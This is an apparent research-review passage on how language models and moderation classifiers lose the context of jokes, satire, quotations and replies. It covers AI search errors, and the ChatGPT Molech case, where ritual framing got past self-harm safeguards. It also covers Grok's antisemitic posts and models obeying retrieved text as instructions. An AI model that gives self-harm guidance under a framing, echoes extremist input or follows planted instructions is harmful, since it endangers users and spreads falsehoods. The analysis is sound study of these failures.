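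When a less credible source's claim appeared more than once, models often chose it over a single statement from a more credible source. This matters for jokes, which people copy from site to site. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2 per cent, while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the models' original preferences between sources. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) keeps the content of a set of records fixed and changes only which records appear to share a source. This grouping affects how much weight models give the evidence. A search system that marked ten copies of a joke as one post might therefore keep a model from treating them as ten independent sources.

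Models can also mistake retrieved text for instructions and carry out what a passage says instead of using it as evidence.

### Missing signals and ignored signals

A model may mishandle a text because a helpful signal was missing or because the model didn't use it. Adding the signal and repeating the test can show which. If the output improves, the signal was missing, and if nothing changes, the model was ignoring it.

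In training, the problem seems to be mostly missing signals. Models responded to a class request, a description of abuse and a site's name, and even random codes helped them learn. Developers could often add such a signal easily from the web addresses they already store, but the model would learn only which words go with which label. A humour-board label would probably teach a model to keep the match joke for humour boards, but it would not teach it that the match is dangerous. A user whose question resembled a humour-board post might still receive the joke as an answer.

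In search, context can be missing or ignored. Designers often leave out the source, although models use it when it is provided. Models make less use of stance. Llama2-7B gained little from a tag that correctly identified sarcasm, and the order of the passages had a larger effect. Models also give some signals too much weight, such as a username that makes a claim seem authoritative. A joke label should avoid that problem, but no study described here tested one on real forum posts, so its effect on current models is unknown.

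The two routes also depend on each other. When Gao and colleagues placed suitable web addresses before test questions, the average score rose by 0.1 points for a model with ordinary training and by 0.5 points for the model trained with site names. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, but it agrees with the experiment about Alice. When a search system prints "humour board" above a passage, the model will make better use of those words if its training data included similar labels.

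## Reported cases in chatbots and AI search

The experiments with labels and sarcasm changed one thing at a time, but nobody can do that with an answer that has already spread online. A reported case shows what a system wrote, and sometimes which page it cited, but rarely the text the model received. Outsiders therefore have to infer which part of the frame was missing and at which step it was lost, and consider whether something else went wrong.

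### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, shown above the ordinary search results. When a user asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, the Overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the idea to a post that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had written 11 years earlier.

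The link between the Overview's glue advice and the Reddit joke is well supported for a case of this kind. 404 Media described the advice as verbatim, and Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, gives the glue as an example of the bad advice that forums sometimes contain. A visitor to Reddit would have seen the username and the surrounding comments. The word "also" suggests that the Overview had put the joke among ordinary tips, as though they all had the same author. The model may never have received the username, or may have received it without using it, and only Google could check which.

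Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, recounts that The Verge later asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza and got the same recommendation, now citing a Business Insider article about the original error. The article mentioned the advice as a famous mistake, but the Overview used it as a recipe. Roytburg describes a feedback loop in which reports of an error supply more text for repeating it. When Fortune reporters tried similar searches, no Overview appeared.

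### Rocks and a geology company

In 2021 the satirical newspaper The Onion published a story in which geologists at Berkeley advised Americans to eat at least one small rock a day. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, reposted it because the photograph showed one of its advisers. The repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), reproduces the text in the style of a news report, above a link to the full article. The Onion's name appears only in a note that the company added in May 2024 to greet "our AI visitors".

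By then an Overview had cited ResFrac as its source. The Journal (2024) reports that the answer credited the advice to the Berkeley geologists and repeated the recommendations of the story's fictional doctor. People had removed part of the satirical frame before any program processed the page, by replacing the name of a satirical newspaper with that of a company with expertise in rocks.

Google attributed the case to a "data void", a subject on which the web has little serious content. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so a search found few pages except the satire. This explains why the page ranked highly, but not fully why the answer presented a joke as advice. The reposted passage ends with people going to hospital because they tried to eat boulders, which is recognizable as a joke even without the website's name. The model may have received only the opening sentences,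 or it may have failed to detect the joke. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because "How many rocks should I eat?" presupposes that some number is right.

Another answer suggests that reposting was not the whole problem. An Overview said that the CIA uses black highlighters, which The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* identified as an Onion joke from 2005. There is no sign that a serious company had reposted that joke. Google listed satire as a general weakness. It said it had limited how much Overviews use humour and users' posts, and had improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

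### ChatGPT and Molech

The sources of the rituals that ChatGPT wrote for journalists in July 2025 are not known, unlike those of the glue and rocks answers. The Atlantic began with a tip from someone who had come across Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, while watching a show. A reporter and two colleagues then got similar results in separate conversations, on free and paid versions, after starting with bland questions about demons. ChatGPT invented ceremonies with names such as "The Gate of the Devourer", offered to make PDFs of them, and gave practical instructions for self-injury.

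Louise Matsakis argued in WIRED that the language came from Warhammer 40,000, a tabletop war game with a fictional planet called Molech. Fans have written a great deal about the game online and share its rulebooks as PDFs, which could explain the offers. On this account, the game's lore lost its fictional context in training, when it was mixed with writing about real religions.

The evidence for this is the shared vocabulary and the PDFs, and both have other explanations. Molech is in the Bible, and occult writers and other fantasy authors have used the name too. The conversations also contained an inverted cross and an invocation of Satan, which suit modern occult writing at least as well as a war game set in space. Chatbots often end an answer by offering to produce a document such as a PDF, and ChatGPT offered another of the journalists a calendar. Nobody has traced any of the phrases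 to a rulebook or a fan page. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't search it as they can an open model's.

Warhammer lore is least able to explain the dangerous part of the answers, the practical advice and encouragement ChatGPT gave. War game lore may describe a blood sacrifice, but there is no reason for it to include guidance for a nervous beginner. Even if Warhammer supplied some of the names, the instructions must have come from elsewhere, either from other training text or from a general tendency to turn any request into steps.

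The Atlantic's own explanation was broader. It said ChatGPT had probably gone wrong because it had learned from a vast amount of online text, which presumably included writing about demonic self-mutilation. The magazine added that ChatGPT's habit of encouraging users, whatever they ask about, increased the danger. When the reporter asked directly for instructions for self-harm, ChatGPT gave a crisis hotline, which suggests that the training text is not the whole explanation. The safeguards failed when the same request was part of a ritual, so the framing of the conversation seems to have made the difference. OpenAI declined an interview. Anyone with access to the same version could have tested the Warhammer theory by asking about a demon that the game never mentions. If ChatGPT produced similar rituals, the game's lore would not be needed to explain them.

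### Secret files and promotional blogs

Also in July 2025, an investor in OpenAI published ChatGPT conversations that read like classified files. Readers saw a resemblance to the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write fictional reports about paranormal objects. The resemblance is stronger evidence than the word "Molech" because it extends to the format of SCP reports, which have numbered entries, access levels and blacked-out passages. But real declassified files, which SCP reports imitate, look similar, and chatbots tend to match a user's style. Without the full conversations, nobody can tell how much the investor's own messages contributed.

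SCP stories are especially easy to mistake for fact outside their website. Searle observed that no property of a text makes it fiction, and SCP writers deliberately leave out the usual signs of fiction. Readers on the website can tell from its name and its other stories that a story is invented, but nothing in a private conversation with a chatbot shows this.

A Google answer about "cavitation surgery", a disputed dental operation on the jawbone, drew on promotional blogs and so presented the operation as more established than it is. The blogs were not fiction, and the bloggers presumably meant what they wrote, but the answer left out that they had something to sell. A data void may also have contributed, since the people who write most about a fringe treatment are often those who offer it. A label for jokes would not have helped in this case, but the web addresses or publishers' names might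 have warned a reader.

### Grok and the posts around it

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update that was active for 16 hours. It said outdated code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). According to The New Arab, Grok's instructions included replying "just like a human" and not being afraid to offend people.

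If xAI is right, the main problem was Grok's instructions rather than a loss of context. The hostile posts were in Grok's input, and the instructions encouraged it to sound like the people who wrote them. The principal, in Goffman's sense, changed because a view that had belonged to an anonymous account now appeared under the name of a company's product. Better labels on the posts would not have helped much if Grok was still instructed to match their tone.

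Musk put more of the blame on users, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. PC Gamer reports that he later blamed a faulty system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) for letting people manipulate it. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes an earlier case from 2016, when Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release.

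A change to the model is another possible cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier. xAI said the fault was independent of the model, but outsiders could not check this. Even if xAI was right, a model must have learned extremist language before an instruction can make it produce such language.

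A second fault, which xAI explained on 15 July, fits context collapse much better. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its surname, it answered "Hitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) adds that Grok was picking up news articles about the earlier scandal. Grok gave the name as its own, although those articles had mentioned it to report a failure.

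The context was probably available this time, because a news report about a scandal normally describes it as one, although a meme may contain little more than the name. xAI could see what Grok had searched for, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess. The company then instructed Grok that, on questions about its identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". This avoids the problem for that topic but does not help Grok distinguish a report from an endorsement on any other.

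### Satire, hoaxes and forged sources

Google's AI Overviews still sometimes presented satire as fact after the company's changes in 2024. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition* describes an Overview that presented a disease from a 2017 joke paper as real. An ordinary Google search returned the paper, which was plainly a fake, but the Overview either lacked this context or failed to use it. The paper's author, a blogger called Neuroskeptic, told The Decoder that the hoax would have seemed less appealing in 2017 to anyone who knew it might contaminate AI databases.

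Other people have since planted falsehoods on purpose. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers published information about an invented illness and chatbots then described it as real, despite obvious signs that it was fake. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* is an interview with Thomas Germain, who tested how easily one person could get ChatGPT and Google's Overviews to spread lies. Germain's hoax differs from DampDave's joke because a hoax is meant to be believed. Restoring the original context is enough to make a joke's meaning clear, but readers need some independent reason to doubt the source of a hoax.

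Propagandists can also fake the source of a claim. In July 2026, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer. A system that trusts source labels without checking them would be more vulnerable to this trick than one that ignores them.

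Chatbots sometimes handle sources well. When NPR and its partner NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts. Many of the posts repeating the number would have lacked that context.

### Why viral cases give no rate

Viral cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, which requires both the number of bad answers and the total number of answers. People share answers that are funny or shocking, and rarely share ordinary correct ones. Ten thousand bad answers a day would be enough to produce new screenshots on social media every day, but if the system gave a billion answers a day, the error rate would be one in 100,000.

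Some of the screenshots were also fake. Google said that Overviews about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant had never appeared. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* independently confirmed that Overviews were telling people to eat rocks, but also reported that many of the most viral images were fake. Other users typed odd questions hoping to get a bad answer. Repeating a search doesn't settle whether a screenshot is real because, as The Decoder notes, Overviews can answer the same question differently within seconds.

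Past failures are a poor guide to how a system behaves now, because a company may have fixed only the questions that were publicized. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's search summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. If Google no longer gives the glue answer, it may have fixed only that question, although the company says it prefers changes that help with many questions at once.

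Google published one figure in 2024, saying that AI Overviews violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. The figure covers harmful, obscene or similar content, not mistakes in general, and Google did not say whether it included the answers about putting glue on pizza or eating rocks. It also counts each question once, whether one person or a million people asked it.

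### Measured error rates

Researchers can measure an error rate by choosing the questions first and then counting errors. Fortune (2025) reports a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University that comes close to testing whether AI search can restore a text's missing context. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

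Three other studies examined Google's AI Overviews in 2026. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Oumi that used difficult factual questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days, from which the resulting Overviews were split into 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,611 health questions put to Google in September. A language model graded those Overviews by criteria that physicians had written.

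| Study | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, as reported by Fortune | Wrong identification of a news article | More than 60% of queries (37% to 94%, depending on the tool) |
| Webb | Wrong answer to the question | About 9% of Overviews |
| Webb | Wrong answer, or any claim without support in the cited text | 61% of Overviews |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim that the cited pages did not support | 11.0% of claims |
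| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement that the cited page did not support | About 43% of statements they could check |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had warned against | 22.2% of Overviews for which physicians had named one |

The numbers differ so much partly because the questions were different. Half of the trending searches were about sport. Oumi's questions came from a set whose builders kept only questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly. Google objected that the set contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The health questions were long, with a median of 31 words.

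The checking methods also differ. Oumi looked only at the fragments of pages that Google marked as its sources, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole text of each page but could not read social media. If social media supported every claim they marked unsupported in Overviews that cited it, their rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3 per cent.

None of these rates measures context collapse, and the most common measure, whether the cited source supports the answer, would miss it. An Overview that tells people to eat a rock a day and cites ResFrac would pass, because its source fully supports it. Support checks instead catch claims missing from the cited pages, as when an Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although no cited page said so.

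Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relation between support and medical quality. Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness (40.4 per cent of the available points) as those with citations (39.2 per cent). This may be because the model writes largely from memory and the system finds matching pages afterwards. If so, the page an Overview cites may not be the source of its wording, so every case in which the citation is the only evidence should be treated with caution. The source of the rocks answer is more certain than most because its wording also matched the satire.

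The physicians' criteria come closer to measuring harm. Most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content, not false statements. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Agnoli and colleagues summarize the result as a lack of basic medical safeguards in the vast majority of Overviews. A summary that drops a source's warning makes the advice less safe, though some sources may have contained no warning. However, 94.9 per cent of Overviews about possible emergencies sent people to care with suitable urgency.

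Overviews now seem to rely little on the kind of forum that supplied the glue advice. Xu and colleagues found that Reddit accounted for 0.87 per cent of Overviews' citations. All the platforms they classed as user-generated, including YouTube and Facebook, made up 14.2 per cent of citations but 49.9 per cent of the links on the first page of results. This fits Google's statement that it had limited such content, although the study has no figures from before the change. Commercial publishers may be the larger concern for health questions, where they made up a larger share of Overviews' citations than of the top ordinary results, while academic and government sites made up a smaller share.

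NPR's test with NewsGuard used questions more like the one about rocks. Half of its 30 questions assumed a false story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, which NPR counted as failures when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The summaries in search engines failed more often than the ordinary results. Google's summaries corrected the story most of the time, but Bing's usually did not. Google called the questions rare and said that many of the answers counted as failures had offered useful context.

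Measuring how often context collapse occurs would require a random sample of answers, the pages behind them, and a judgment of whether the text on each page was a joke, a quotation, a story or an advertisement. Outsiders can sample the answers and judge the pages, but identifying the pages depends on records of what the model received, which the companies hold.

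## Tests of toxicity classifiers with and without the conversation

Outsiders rarely know what text a chatbot received before it gave a bad answer, but researchers testing a toxicity classifier choose its input. They can have the classifier score a comment alone and again with the comment it replies to (the parent comment), then compare both scores with human judgments.

### How a classifier learns from comments read alone

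Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that human raters have labelled. The classifier learns to predict, from a comment's words, how likely raters are to call it toxic. For Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, the raters saw each comment without any comment it was replying to and chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic".

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of a post that reads "Keep the hell out". It looks hostile, but it was a reply to "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Raters who don't see the question have to guess what the writer meant, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to reproduce their guesses. The conversation is therefore missing from both the text the classifier scores and the labels it learned from,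 and adding the previous post after training restores it only to the text.

### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, was the standard tool for scoring toxicity for almost a decade. Programs sent it a text and received a toxicity score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 papers that used or studied it. According to an interview with a Jigsaw manager in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

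Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether people leave depends on who they are and what others have already said, but Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, took only a short text as input. The same words therefore got the same score in a quarrel and among friends.

Hartmann and colleagues describe other weaknesses. The rating instructions let people label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, although the public definition also required that it drive readers away. Jigsaw had scaled the scores to an artificial collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70 per cent of people would object. Jigsaw also retrained the model without keeping earlier versions available. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues had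 asked language models to complete, 49 per cent fewer counted as toxic.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, partly because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old score or obtain a new one. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new tools with it on those texts. However, they will not be able to test how changing a word or adding a parent comment affects Perspective's score.

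The closure also ends developers' circular practice of filtering training data with Perspective and then using it to grade the resulting models. If Perspective misclassified a dialect as abuse, the filter would remove that dialect from the training text, the model would rarely write it, and Perspective would score the result as an improvement. Its replacements may have similar faults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, while outsiders can't inspect its closed competitors.

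### Why adding the conversation seemed useless

An early test suggested that classifiers lost little by ignoring the conversation. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave two separate groups of raters 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the comment it replied to and the title of the discussion. The groups gave different labels to 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. Raters labelled nine of these toxic only with context and four toxic only without it. One comment that is hard to judge alone, "Great argument!", answered somebody who had called another editor "inherently stupid".

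The researchers then had people label 20,000 more comments, half of them in context, and trained several classifiers with and without access to the parent comment. Access to the parent did not consistently improve the classifiers' performance. Perspective did slightly better when it received the parent and the comment as one text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-dependent comments were simply too rare, and some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that a share q of comments depends on context, and that adding the parent changes a classifier's accuracy by a on those comments and by b on the rest:

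overall change = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If 5.2 per cent of comments depend on context, a gain of 20 points on those comments adds only about one point overall. If the extra text also makes the classifier one point worse on all the other comments, the two effects almost cancel out.

The rarity of context-dependent comments affects training as well. The classifiers trained only on the new labels had about 6,000 comments each, of which perhaps 300 depended on context. Perspective was trained on millions of comments, but without the comments they replied to. The tests also had too few toxic comments to reveal a modest improvement. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, and each test used a fifth of the 10,000, which included about 30 toxic comments.

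### Looking where context matters

Xenos and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Wikipedia study, took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments and had five new raters judge each one with its parent. They then measured how much the judgments differed:

δ = share of raters who call a post toxic without its parent − share who do so with it

Seeing the parent post made no difference to the toxicity ratings of 66.1 per cent of posts, and 94.7 per cent kept the same label, toxic or non-toxic. But the ratings of some posts changed greatly. In one reply, the writer asked whether the other person was revealing "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw the reply alone, 70 per cent called it toxic. None of the raters who also saw the parent post did. That post claimed that a group of foreigners had destroyed the environment at home and were coming to do the same again.

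Giving Perspective the parent post clearly reduced its error on posts where δ was at least 0.2 in either direction. Over all 10,000 posts, the benefit was not visible in the average error, as the formula predicts. Even with the parent post, Perspective's error was higher on posts that depended more on context, probably because it was trained on labels from raters who saw no parent posts.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined why labels change when raters see the conversation. They used about 8,000 tweets that another team had asked people to label twice, first without context and then with up to five earlier tweets. One of the researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and concluded that context had been necessary for 55 per cent of them, or about 7 per cent of the whole collection. For the rest, the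 raters had made a mistake in one of the rounds or the tweet was unclear with or without context. Many of the tweets that stopped seeming toxic contained swear words used only for emphasis.

For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) searched Reddit for difficult comments. They collected pairs in which at least one comment contained a word from a list of hate terms, and asked raters to sort the replies into hate, counterspeech and neutral. One reply, "A brick is more effective", seemed neutral alone but answered a comment about hitting a woman in the face with a chair.

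| Study | Comments | Context shown to raters | Labels that changed | More common direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 5.2% | Towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | 5.3% | Away from toxic |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | About 8,000 tweets | One to five earlier tweets | 12% | Away from toxic |
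| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies found through hate words | Parent | 38.3% | Mixed (three labels) |

The share of context-dependent comments thus varies with how researchers select the comments, and labels can change in more ways when raters have three options instead of two. Some of the changes are also unrelated to context, because different people judged the two versions in the Wikipedia, news and Reddit studies, and raters often disagree about the same text.

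Classifiers gained less from context than the changes in human judgments might suggest. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, adding the parent comment raised a classifier's average F1 score from 0.58 to 0.61. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of comments needing a flag that receive one. With extra training data, the scores were 0.61 without the parent comment and 0.64 with it.

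The way a classifier receives the conversation also affects its performance. Anuchitanukul and colleagues found that joining the earlier comments and the new one into one text lowered the F1 score on seven of eight test sets, partly because the model cut off long inputs. Another version read the earlier comments one at a time and kept a running summary. On Reddit comments that raters had marked as needing context, it scored 0.681, compared with 0.562 for a model that saw only the comment. Every comment in that test was abusive, so a model could have raised its score just by flagging more comments. But this version also did slightly better on the full collection, which included harmless comments (0.525 against 0.511).

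Later results are also mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) reports that classifiers detect abusive replies substantially better when they also use features of the parent tweet. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites studies in which unselected context made little difference or hurt performance, and others in which article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by two to six points. Most systems still classify each comment alone, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

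### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

People may judge the same conversation differently. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Half of each post's ratings came from members of the group it mentioned. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for posts about Asians they more often missed harm that members recognized.

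The researchers treated the members' judgments as correct and tested existing moderation tools, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The tools averaged 63.6 per cent accuracy on the full test set and 59.6 per cent on the posts that came with a conversation. Both results are poor, since about 40 per cent of the posts in the collection were toxic and a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

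The researchers compared the full test set with a subset of it, the posts that had conversations, so the lower figure doesn't show that context made the tools perform worse. A fair test would have scored the same posts with and without their conversations.

The material was also artificial. The posts came from Toxigen, a machine-written collection, and GPT-4o wrote one comment to precede each post and one to follow it. Human checkers approved 86 per cent of these conversations, but the results may not carry over to real threads, where people have histories with each other and wander off the subject.

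A small Llama model scored 64.3 per cent on the full test set and 59.2 per cent on the posts with conversations. After training on the other ModelCitizens posts, it scored 75.2 and 74.5 per cent, nearly closing the gap. Some of the gain may come from learning patterns in machine-written text, but the result suggests that a model can learn to handle conversations if its training examples include them.

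The source of the training labels mattered less. A version trained on the combined ratings of members and outsiders scored 74.9 per cent, a difference of about two posts in a test set of 669. A version trained on outsiders' ratings alone scored 72.3 per cent.

### When "you" counts as toxic

With Perspective closing, many researchers will use general language models to label comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this approach on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. They found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistakes addressing someone for abusing them. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

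Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12.1 per cent of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 50.9 per cent of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, the figures were 5.9 and 10.0 per cent. Haiku was stricter in general, flagging 22 per cent of all comments when the raters' majority flagged 7.6 per cent, but that wouldn't make its false positive rate quadruple with the number of pronouns. The rate also rose steeply with pronoun count among comments of similar length, and among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong.

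This bias can create false findings about how people argue. Replies address somebody more often than opening comments do. Among non-toxic comments, 23 per cent of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61 per cent of those at least six replies down. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. A researcher who relied on Haiku would therefore conclude that discussions on these sites become more toxic as they go on.

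The pronouns might only have accompanied the real cause, such as disagreement. To test this, Yue and Vance rewrote 24,116 comments in the third person, so that "You're lecturing a fence post" became "They're lecturing a fence post", and had Haiku label both versions. They define distortion as the rise per reply level in a model's labels minus the rise in the raters' labels. Rewriting reduced Haiku's distortion from 1.23 points per level to 0.40, so the pronouns caused about two-thirds of it. In clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the reverse change from "they" to "you" raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 per cent.

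Changing a pronoun can also change the speech act. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader, while the version with "they" is gossip about somebody else, so Haiku may be right to treat some of these pairs differently. But no rater had called that comment toxic, and the result was nearly the same in a more careful test, in which another model paraphrased comments while keeping their meaning and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7 per cent of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1 per cent of those in the third person.

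### Why the parent comment made the distortion worse

When Yue and Vance added the parent, Haiku's distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. The parent should have reduced the distortion, since it shows that "you" is just the person being answered.

The parent comment often contains a "you" too. The rise in Haiku's false positives almost disappeared when the comparison was limited to pairs of comments with equal numbers of second-person words. But rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only 25 per cent of the distortion among replies where either comment addressed somebody. With the parent present, the pronouns therefore mostly indicate which exchanges Haiku will misjudge and cause only some of the mistakes.

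The remaining mistakes were concentrated in exchanges where both people had addressed somebody. Even after rewriting, Haiku wrongly flagged 30 per cent of such replies at the first level and 41 per cent at the fifth level or deeper. The model may associate long exchanges with quarrels, whatever the two people are saying, but the experiment doesn't identify the feature responsible.

Haiku might instead have detected hostility that the original raters missed because they never saw the parent comments. Yue and Vance tested this with the labels from Xenos and colleagues, whose raters did see them. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level in those labels but rose by 1.92 in Haiku's.

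Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion by 0.26 points, and letting it reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83 points.

Other models share the bias to different degrees. Yue and Vance set seven language models to flag as many comments as the raters had. Each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. The bias distorted the trend less at this setting, by 0.39 points per level for Haiku and by an amount indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma. Haiku also flagged text containing "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party.

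### Supplying context and using it

A classifier that uses context well should change its judgments in the same direction as people do when the conversation changes. To compare the two, Yue and Vance calculated how many times as likely a reply was to be labeled toxic when its parent comment was toxic as when it was not. For the same replies, the ratio was 2.48 among raters who saw each comment alone and 3.36 among raters who also saw the parent. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 without the parent to 1.24 with it.

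The parent comment evidently affected Haiku's classifications. When given both comments, Haiku flagged 73 per cent of toxic replies to civil comments but only 69 per cent of toxic replies to toxic ones, as if a rude reply looked milder beside a rude parent. Without the parent, there was no such gap.

Human raters can also fail to use context. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that raters who received more of the thread tended to ignore it completely. They therefore showed only the parent comment and the title, and asked each rater a question that required reading the parent: whether it was more toxic than the comment being rated, less toxic or about the same.

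Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept information about who is speaking, who is the target and what came before. When this information is missing, they want the tool to report that it is missing instead of scoring the text as though context were irrelevant. Providing this context would reduce privacy somewhat, because the tool would have to handle personal data about the people in the conversation.

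To get a classifier to use the context, developers need training labels from people who have read the conversation, and tests that put the same comment after different parent comments. A good classifier would let "Keep the hell out" pass after a question about a film and flag it after a message from a new neighbour. If it flags both, it is not using the conversation it was given.

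## Audits of moderation systems on quotation, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Few ordinary comments need context to be classified correctly, so a classifier can misread most of the ones that do and still score well on average. Researchers have therefore built tests only from difficult cases, in which people quote abusive words, argue against them or use them among friends.

### Matched sentences and dialect

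HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021), a prominent early example of such an audit, sets hateful English sentences beside harmless ones with similar wording, including counterspeech, negated statements and reclaimed slurs. A pair in this style might be "Left-handers are vermin" and "Nobody should say that left-handers are vermin". A classifier that reacts only to the shared words gives both sentences the same label, so it gets one wrong. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues recount in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) that Perspective API had fewer faults on HateCheck than openly available classifiers did, but still had serious trouble with counterspeech, negation and reclaimed slurs. HateCheck did not cover dialects, or hostility that avoids obvious words.

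In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate-speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. The blocklist behind C4 produced a similar gap by matching single words. A classifier can also learn to associate subtler features, such as spelling and grammar, with abuse if the people who labelled its training examples mistook friendly talk for abuse.

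Training sets can also be skewed towards a few authors. Hartmann and colleagues report that in one well-known set of tweets, a single author wrote 70 per cent of the sexist tweets and a single author wrote 90 per cent of the racist ones. A classifier trained on such a set may learn one person's writing habits and miss the same insult from other people.

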